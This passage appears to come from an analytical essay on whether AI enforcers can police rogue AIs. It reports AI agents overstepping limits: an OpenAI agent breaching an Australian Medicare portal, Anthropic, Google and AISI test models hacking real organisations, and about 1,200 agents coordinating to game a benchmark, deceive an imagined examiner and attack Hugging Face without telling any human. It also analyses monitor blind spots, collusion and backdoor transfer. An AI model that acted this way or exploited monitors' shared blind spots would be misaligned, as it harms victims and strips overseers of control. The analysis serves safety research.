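Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an offender could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro was clearly the weaker attacker in this test, and 70 attempts with it may achieve less than one with Opus. But Zuckerberg's argument depends on offenders being able to afford far fewer copies than the police, and a price difference this large reduces the police's advantage.

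A lead of four to seven months is useful against a criminal with an open model, but it may be useless against a rogue AI, which could be the newest closed model. Developers test their latest models for weeks or months before selling them. If a model goes rogue during those tests, the police may be several months behind it. The most serious incidents of 2026 did involve agents that developers were still training or testing.

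### Who the police would be

When people say the police will have AI, they usually mean the state will. In 2026, the strongest AI, the best evidence and the legal power to act belonged to different parties.

| Party | AI it can use | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own strongest models, including unreleased ones | Full logs of their own agents | Stop, retrain or withdraw their own closed models |
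| Platforms, such as hosting and cloud companies | Open models, and closed ones that developers sell them | Activity on their own services | Suspend accounts and cut off computing power |
| Public agencies | Open models, and closed ones that developers sell them or let them test | Their own networks, tip-offs, and records they can legally demand | Search, seize, fine and prosecute |

Developers use AI to monitor their own agents, which is probably the closest thing to AI policing AI that already exists on a large scale. A developer can read an agent's logs and stop it within seconds, without a warrant. But the developer has commercial reasons to avoid delays and bad publicity, and it has no authority over other companies' agents.

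Developers also restrict their best cyber models to users they choose, which keeps those models away from criminals and gives the chosen defenders a head start. A large bank or a national security agency has a good chance of being chosen, but a rogue AI could look for a way in through a small hospital or a statistics office that doesn't have access.

The law gives public agencies some power over developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits. These powers could make developers monitor their agents properly, which may prevent more harm than pursuing the agents afterwards. But the powers take months to work, and they apply to companies. A regulator that learns of an intrusion from a company's report cannot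 itself stop the next one while it is happening.

Public agencies that use frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available, against AI agents are harder to find. Britain may come closest. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by the government's technology department (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), describes a joint unit that is exploring how to use frontier AI to defend government systems. That should help against both human and AI intruders, but the unit doesn't track down rogue AIs. The UK government describes AISI as building scientific capability within the state and working with developers to test their systems and fix weaknesses before wide use. Officials learn what a model can do, but they don't control its running copies.

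### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how this division worked in practice. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

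The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on a website run by the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

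| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 89 |
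| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | About 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed earlier activity and discovered the breach itself. The company told reporters that it was looking for misaligned behaviour by its models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. People can't read that many, so software must have done most of the sorting, but it is unclear whether an AI model recognised the breach.

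The government's systems missed the hack, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia already had a 24-hour security centre, but it had no access to OpenAI's logs, and nobody there was looking for an AI agent in a public statistics portal.

Better AI could have shortened the first 55 days. An AI monitor at OpenAI could have read the agent's actions as they happened, and one at Services Australia could have detected strange instructions reaching the server. The agency could also have used AI to test the portal in advance. OpenAI's agent found the flaw during a research task, so a similar model instructed to look for flaws would have had a good chance of finding it too.

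The delay over the next 29 days had little to do with the strength of anyone's AI. OpenAI knew about the breach and said it spent the time validating and investigating the facts. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI then emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian, reports that the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. A legal duty to report such breaches within a day or two, to an office expecting such reports, would probably have saved more time than a smarter model. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had broken the law, and the government was considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

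The breach did limited damage, and the portal held no individual medical records. It was also an easy test of enforcement, because OpenAI kept its logs, reviewed them and told the victim. If an agent had deleted its traces, or if OpenAI had said nothing, the Australian government might still not know.

### Protection from an AI by the same AI

Australia relied on OpenAI to tell it what OpenAI's agent had done. If one company's AI became much stronger than everyone else's, a state could also depend on that company for nearly all its protection.

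Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and they may come to need AI for the same reason. AI may be the only thing fast enough to repair the flaws that other AI finds, or to follow frauds that involve millions of transactions. For now, the leading companies are within a few months of one another in capability, so a government that distrusts OpenAI's model can use Anthropic's or Google's to monitor it.

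A lead of a few months could become much more important if AI took over most of the work of improving AI. If a company's AI doubles in ability every d months, a lead of m months makes it

2^(m/d)

times as capable as its nearest rival. When ability doubles every eight months, a four-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.4, and the rival's AI can still do useful police work. When ability doubles every month, the same lead is worth a factor of 16. A feedback loop that shortened the doubling time could therefore turn a close race into a rout before the rivals had lost a single month.

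The state might then find that no other AI could follow what the leading company's AI was doing, and it would have to rely on that same AI for protection against it. This would be dangerous even if the company had solved alignment. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive rather than the law, the police and the army would be relying on AI that was loyal to someone outside the state. The company could also refuse to sell its best model and use it to develop weapons that threatened the state.

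The argument depends on a fast feedback loop that puts one company far ahead, which Assadi and Hanson both consider unlikely. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with their view so far, because even free models have stayed within about four months of the best. But those figures cover only released models. A company whose AI was improving very quickly might keep it for its own use, and its lead would then grow without showing up in the figures.

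Governments could try to keep several companies' AI equally capable, so that each company's AI could check the others'. This would prevent dependence on one supplier, but it is difficult to arrange, and it could make every supplier's AI less trustworthy because companies in a close race have less time to make their AI safe. Governments could instead require the leading company to disclose what its unreleased models can do and show whose orders they follow. Independent inspectors would have to verify this information. If they needed AI strong enough to examine the leader's models, the leader might be the only company that could supply it.

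## Do enforcer AIs and rogue AIs fail together?

If inspectors had to use the leading company's AI to examine that same AI, the checker would be as capable as the suspect, but the two might share blind spots. If the model tends to accept a certain excuse for copying files, the inspectors' instance of it will too. The suspect could work out which excuses are likely to succeed by considering which ones it would believe itself.

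Nobody has to be disloyal for this to happen. Enforcers can fail together with offenders even if every enforcer AI does its honest best.

### Routes to shared failure

The most direct way for enforcer and rogue AIs to share a weakness is to run the same model. But different models can also share weaknesses because they learned from the same data. Developers train their models on much the same public text and code, including its mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of errors.

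Similar training methods can also make AIs fail together. If two developers reward the same behaviour and use the same tests to decide when a model is ready, both models may learn the same bad habits. Training one model on another's outputs can also pass on the other model's faults. Finally, the fault may lie in the surrounding software, since even two excellent monitors that read the same log will both miss anything that isn't recorded there.

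Buying the second monitor from another company closes only some of these routes. Ghanem notes that a different vendor usually uses different training methods and perhaps a different ancestor model, but rarely different public data. Standards for checking software have long accepted a separate organisation as a sign of independent judgement, but it is a much weaker sign if both organisations license the same model.

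People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 24 of the versions failed at least sometimes, and that they failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. Some inputs were hard, and people with similar training got them wrong in similar ways.

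### Why a third monitor may add almost nothing

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of offences. If their failures are independent, all three miss an offence only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that 5% of offences defeat every monitor at once, because of a blind spot they all share, and that each monitor still misses 10% overall. Each must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining offences. The chance that all three miss is

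0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

| Number of monitors | All miss, if failures are independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

Adding a second monitor nearly halves the misses, but adding a third hardly reduces them further. Anyone who tested the monitors one at a time would see the same 10% miss rate in both columns, and could believe the monitors together were fifty times better than they are.

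The general rule for two monitors is

chance that both miss = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the offences that are hard for A are also hard for B. In the example it is about 0.043, which is more than four times the product of the two miss rates. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the monitors' failures, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together.

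The five per cent figure is also an average across offences, but a rogue AI can choose which offence to commit. If it knows the monitors' shared blind spot, it can evade all of them every time.

### Measured errors

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, mostly on test questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI judges are more lenient towards models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Nine judge models marked the open answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model, meaning how much their answers, including wrong ones, overlapped beyond what their accuracy would explain.

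The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was because the more similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Alibaba model, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in the same family as correct, but only 67% of those from a large Meta model that had done considerably better on the multiple-choice version.

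Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. This result is a correlation on multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish the cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared flaw, since one wrong answer is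 often closer to the truth than the others and good models would be more likely to choose it.

In that study, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A government could therefore buy monitors from two suppliers and get little more protection than one monitor would provide.

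Two studies from 2026 turned such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. This is remarkably close to the invented 5% above. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of the 100 people, however, and some of the items were ambiguous.

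Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs about safety, their accuracy averaged only 71%, and a majority vote among them was slightly less accurate, at 68%.

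An enforcer AI may still fail alongside a rogue AI even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports correlated forecasting errors among models from different organisations.

None of these judges was looking for crimes, and nobody was trying to fool them, so the measurements don't give a miss rate for AI police. A monitor with logs, tools and time might find evidence that settles a case that three quick opinions would all get wrong. But an offender looking for the monitors' shared blind spot would make their errors overlap more. The measurements are still good evidence that multiplying the miss rates of several leading models gives far too low an estimate of how often they would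 all miss the same crime.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one model on another's outputs can transfer preferences as well as mistakes. In an experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the numbers contained no reference to cats. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

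Suppose a police force trains a cheap monitor on material written by a larger model. If the larger model has a hidden bad trait, the monitor may pick it up even if every suspicious sentence is deleted from the material. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that this process can transfer a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and a tendency to hack. The effect depends heavily on the exact set-up.

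Training the monitor from a different base model may weaken subliminal learning without preventing it. The original experiments suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same base model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that they need not have the same starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Transfer between model families does seem much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The student from the Qwen family named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the one from Meta's Llama family did so in only a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

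*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait leaves traces in the numbers a model generates, and that these traces are largely specific to that model, so a different model picks up less of the trait. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a popular and efficient training method, whereas *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect can occur without LoRA.

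For now, a different base model is a sensible precaution that greatly reduces the risk without removing it. Even a few per cent, which is small for a preference about cats, would be large for a monitor's willingness to let an attack through.

### From shared errors to shared aims

Correlated answers on a test show that models have similar knowledge and habits of judgement, but not that they have the same goals. Similarly, two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook may make the same wrong diagnosis, but if one of them deliberately poisons patients, it doesn't follow that the other does too.

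However, mistakes that AI systems share about what is good could become shared dispositions, because developers increasingly use AI judges to decide which behaviour to reward in training. If two companies' judges overlook the same kind of deception, both companies will reward it and may end up with deceptive models. Hossain and colleagues point out that errors shared by several judges can survive a vote among them and enter the training data.

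Models resemble each other in their choices as well as their mistakes. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes games in which players pick among options. When players weren't rewarded for matching or differing from each other's choices, the language models' choices were much more alike than people's.

Two AIs with the same disposition are not necessarily allies. Two burglars may be equally greedy, but each would still be glad to see the other arrested if there were a reward. Copies of a scheming AI would let each other go only if they wanted the same outcome for the world. Correlated errors are therefore good evidence that AIs miss the same things, but only weak evidence that they share a goal.

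### The same summer at several companies

The incidents of 2026 show models' dispositions more directly, because models from several companies attacked real targets within a few months. The attack on Hugging Face involved only OpenAI's agents, but it led other companies to search their own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April. All six were in tests run with Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses the security of AI models. The models were asked to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

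The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and its harmful code ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it published enough detail for others to dispute it.

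Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real firm, as had happened in one of Anthropic's cases. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026) reports that the model was not Google's newest, and that Google confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta also had an incident, which it said in August involved neither an escape from a sealed environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to Haber.ba's *AI se oteo kontroli*.

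According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular says that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were a single issue, which it reported to all four companies in late July. This suggests that the four companies' models did not go wrong independently. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, likewise interprets the Google case as human error. A model that is told to break into a company, and assured that nothing around it is real, can break into the wrong company without having a bad character.

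The common fault explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising where it was. It also can't explain what happened in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its own tests and had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking challenges by seven models, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations.

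| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence with a hard task. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

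The table shows that models from two developers can overstep in the same way, though at very different rates. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are unreliable because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left. AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

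The most plausible explanation is that a faulty test set-up caused most of the Irregular cases, and that leading models from at least two developers also tend to pursue a task past its limits, though to very different degrees. Nothing in these incidents suggests that the models shared a goal, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing any goal of its own.

The faulty set-up may be the more worrying half for policing. One supplier's mistake removed the barrier around the models of four competing companies, and nobody at Anthropic, Google or Irregular acted on it for two months or more. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Competing developers that share a few testing firms, cloud companies and security suppliers can lose their protection on the same day, even if their models differ.

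An enforcer AI that also tends to overstep might pursue offenders too aggressively rather than overlook them. For example, it might chase one through the computers of a hospital that had nothing to do with the case.

### What diversity would cost

Optimists can reply that if copies of one model fail together, governments can buy several models and pay for some to be made deliberately different. This reply is strong because even a mediocre monitor is valuable if its failures are independent of the others'. Adding a hundred monitors with the same blind spot to the three that together miss 5% of offences would leave the figure at 5%, while adding one that misses 30% of offences, independently of the others, would cut it to 1.5%.

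Monitors that make different errors from leading models may already exist. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9.

The mixed panel was less accurate on the main set of questions, where the open models were right only 66% of the time. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On the safety questions the mixed panel did better, 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Police could keep weaker monitors from outvoting the best one by investigating whenever any monitor raises an alarm, but this would produce more false alarms. A weak monitor that wrongly flags one action in ten would produce 100,000 false alarms for every million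 innocent actions.

Weak monitors differ from strong models partly because they are weak. They would help catch an offence that a strong model overlooks because of a quirk, but would be much less useful against one that only a strong model can understand. Police who need monitors that are both strong and different have very few leading developers to choose from, and the evidence so far is that those developers' models become more alike as they improve. If the error correlation among leading models stays at 0.56, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges.

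A government could pay a developer to build a strong model with different data or training methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* recommends such deliberate variety, including training models specifically to avoid each other's errors. But a developer that gives up the best data and methods will probably get a worse model for the same money, and would have to repeat the expense with every generation. Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is an open problem. Their experiments also give developers a selfish reason to want variety, because a strong model learned more from a weaker teacher when the two made different mistakes.

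Some diversity is easier to get because it doesn't require another language model. Ghanem recommends mathematical proofs and conventional programs that test code by fixed rules, for the kinds of fault they cover. Human reviewers are another source of diversity, like the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code. They are slow, and they stop being independent if they read the AI's verdict too early, so a police force would do well to have them reach their own verdict first.

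Buyers would also have to test whether they got the variety they paid for, and a low correlation between the systems' votes wouldn't prove it. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers to some questions so that judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The panel's decisions became less reliable, yet the measured correlation between its votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. To discover the problem, the researchers needed questions whose answers they already trusted. Police can create such tests for ordinary offences by staging them, but it is much harder to stage a convincing takeover attempt by an AI more capable than any yet seen.

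## Would enforcer AIs collude with the AIs they police?

A monitor that reports nothing during a break-in may have failed to recognise the break-in, or may have recognised it and deliberately kept quiet. The second case is collusion, which means secret cooperation between AI systems against the people they serve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word a little more broadly, for cooperation in settings where people don't want it, such as markets. It lists collusion among the dangers to safety schemes that set AIs against one another.

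Better training or more information will help an honest monitor catch offences it has been missing, but a colluding monitor has already detected the offence, and better information may only make it more useful to the offender.

Colluders don't need to share a goal. The truck manufacturers in the European cartel each wanted money for themselves. Similarly, an enforcer AI like those in Clymer and colleagues' police force could let a rogue AI go in exchange for a share of what it gains.

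Collusion can be explicit, where the parties communicate and agree on what to do, or tacit, where each party learns that it does better by holding back as long as the other does too. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high for years without their owners ever speaking, because each owner has noticed that the other matches any price cut by the evening. Two enforcer AIs that check each other's work could similarly learn that every accusation brings a counter-accusation and stop making them, without any agreement that people could find by reading all their messages.

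### A watchdog's choice

Suppose a watchdog with aims of its own discovers a takeover plot. If it reports the plot, people believe it with probability b and give it a reward worth R. If they don't believe it, it suffers a cost K, such as a penalty for a false alarm. If it keeps quiet, the plot succeeds with probability q and the watchdog receives its share of the winnings, V. If the plot fails, the watchdog loses L. Reporting is the better choice when

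bR − (1 − b)K > qV − (1 − q)L.

Suppose the plot has a 0.6 chance of success, ruling the world is worth 100, and the rogue AI offers the watchdog half, so V is 50. Suppose also that L is 50, R is 20, K is 10 and b is 0.8. Reporting is then worth 14 and silence is worth 10, so the watchdog reports. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Watchdog's choice |
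|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 | 10 | Reports |
| Chance of being believed falls to 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Keeps quiet |
| Reward doubles to 40 | 30 | 10 | Reports |
| Plot's chance of success falls to 0.3 | 14 | −20 | Reports |
| Silence can pass for an honest mistake, so L falls to 5 | 14 | 28 | Keeps quiet |
| Watchdog wants exactly what the rogue AI wants, so V is 100 | 14 | 40 | Keeps quiet |

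With the other numbers unchanged, the watchdog needs at least a two-thirds chance of being believed. Evidence that people can check for themselves raises that chance, b. Cutting the penalty for false alarms lowers K, but it also weakens the deterrent against false accusations.

L may be the hardest term to keep high. A watchdog that kept quiet about a failed plot can plausibly claim that it didn't notice, since AI monitors often do miss things. People could weaken this excuse by regularly staging offences of the same kind. A watchdog that caught nine out of ten staged break-ins would have trouble explaining why it missed the real one, unless it could tell which break-ins were staged.

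The value of q depends on what the other watchdogs do. If a watchdog expects all the others to stay silent, the plot looks promising and silence is the better choice. If it expects one of them to report, q falls towards zero and silence is worth nearly −50. The same group of watchdogs could therefore all stay silent or all report, depending on what each expects of the others. Antitrust authorities exploit this uncertainty when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

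All of this assumes a selfish watchdog. A loyal one would count a successful takeover as a loss, so V would be negative and it would report even if it doubted that anyone would listen. In the example, a watchdog that shared the plotters' goal would report only if people offered it a reward worth more than 52.5, over half the value it places on ruling the world.

### Secrecy and numbers

Adding enforcer AIs makes a plot harder to keep secret if each one decides independently whether to report it. If each has only a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that none of n enforcers reports is 0.95 to the power n.

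| Number of watchdogs | Plot stays secret if all decide independently | If they come in groups of five copies that decide alike | If all are copies that decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 81% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36% | 95% |

If enforcer AIs are copies that always make the same decision, a hundred of them are no more likely to report misconduct than one, because either all of them will report it or none will. Real copies will be somewhat less uniform, since each sees different evidence and a language model's output is partly random.

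People also have to believe a report. If they have an independent 50% chance of dismissing each one, the chance that 20 independent watchdogs fail to expose the plot rises from 36% to 60%. For 100 watchdogs, it rises from 0.6% to 8%.

Having many watchdogs also makes bribery harder. If a rogue AI had to split the winnings equally with 20 watchdogs, each share would be worth less than 5, and staying silent would be worth about −17 to each watchdog. This applies to Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, which would have to divide the winnings, but not to copies that all want the same outcome for the world.

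### Sanctions in a simulated market

Simulated markets are convenient for measuring collusion because economists can calculate what firms would do if each looked after only itself. In the Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had language models run two firms that both sold the same two products, in a game based on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues.

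In that earlier experiment, the price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total amount of it that both firms produce. Suppose firm A can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and firm B's costs are the reverse. If each firm maximizes only its own profit, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price of each product is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market and each makes only 60 units of its cheaper product, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could then earn another 200 in one round by entering the other's market, so the arrangement lasts only if both stay out.

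The models in the 2026 experiment could see up to 30 rounds of results and keep notes, but couldn't send each other messages, so any collusion was tacit, or at least had to work through the quantities themselves. The researchers tried three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In one, nothing restrained the firms. In another, each model's instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program watched the market for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspensions.

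| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The sanctions worked much better, though the program had to use them often, issuing 427 fines and taking some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

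The researchers judged collusion partly by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, which were the same signs that the program punished. The models may have learned to avoid these signs while still keeping prices up. The 16% drop in profits suggests that competition increased, but fines account for some of that drop.

Three of the six pairings combined models from different developers. Without governance, these pairs colluded about as much as pairs of identical models, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.0 for the identical pairs. A government that buys its enforcer AIs from several suppliers may reduce their shared blind spots, but this result is no reason to expect less tacit collusion.

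The enforcer in this experiment was a fixed program with no aims, so nobody could bribe it, and the experiment did not test whether an AI enforcer would take the offenders' side. The results are still good evidence that AI offenders respond to penalties when their conduct is visible in public numbers.

### How 1,200 isolated agents joined forces

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest documented case of AI agents cooperating against their developer's wishes. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

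OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the string. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

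Late on 8 July, an agent given an impossible exercise left a note in a software repository that the other agents could reach, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to get the hidden strings without solving the exercises. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an examiner would read their records and fail anyone who had cheated. Most of what they did next was an attempt to deceive this examiner, which didn't exist. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the string, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

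The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it recruited passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. The agents developed rules for placing holds on shared equipment and vetoing risky steps. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, heard none and went ahead.

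Some experiments could ruin an agent's own exercise while giving the other agents useful information. Agents about to run out of their allotted resources often volunteered to run them, and others pressed those that hesitated. One reluctant agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR noticed no agents that took help from the board without contributing. Human conspiracies usually have to pay or threaten members to get this kind of effort.

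Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about the examiner. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in all. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

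About 95% of the participants were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. The model's agents had also trained during the weeks when an earlier unauthorised message board was in use. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. The agents' solidarity may therefore have come from this particular training, so other AIs may not behave the same way.

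### Who objected, and who raised the alarm

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. METR describes one agent that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher from a hijacked account. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

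No agent told a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no user in the conversation to tell and didn't look for another way to report. A few took their concerns to the message board instead. One agent that came across an exposed private key urgently asked the other agents to contain the problem, as if they were the proper authority.

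If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 0.25% chance of reporting, independent of the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be only about 5%. The agents were clearly not independent, since most were copies and all could read the same messages. But the figure suggests that a plotter would run little risk of being reported by agents like these.

The alarms came from people and from security software.

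| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | No adequate response |
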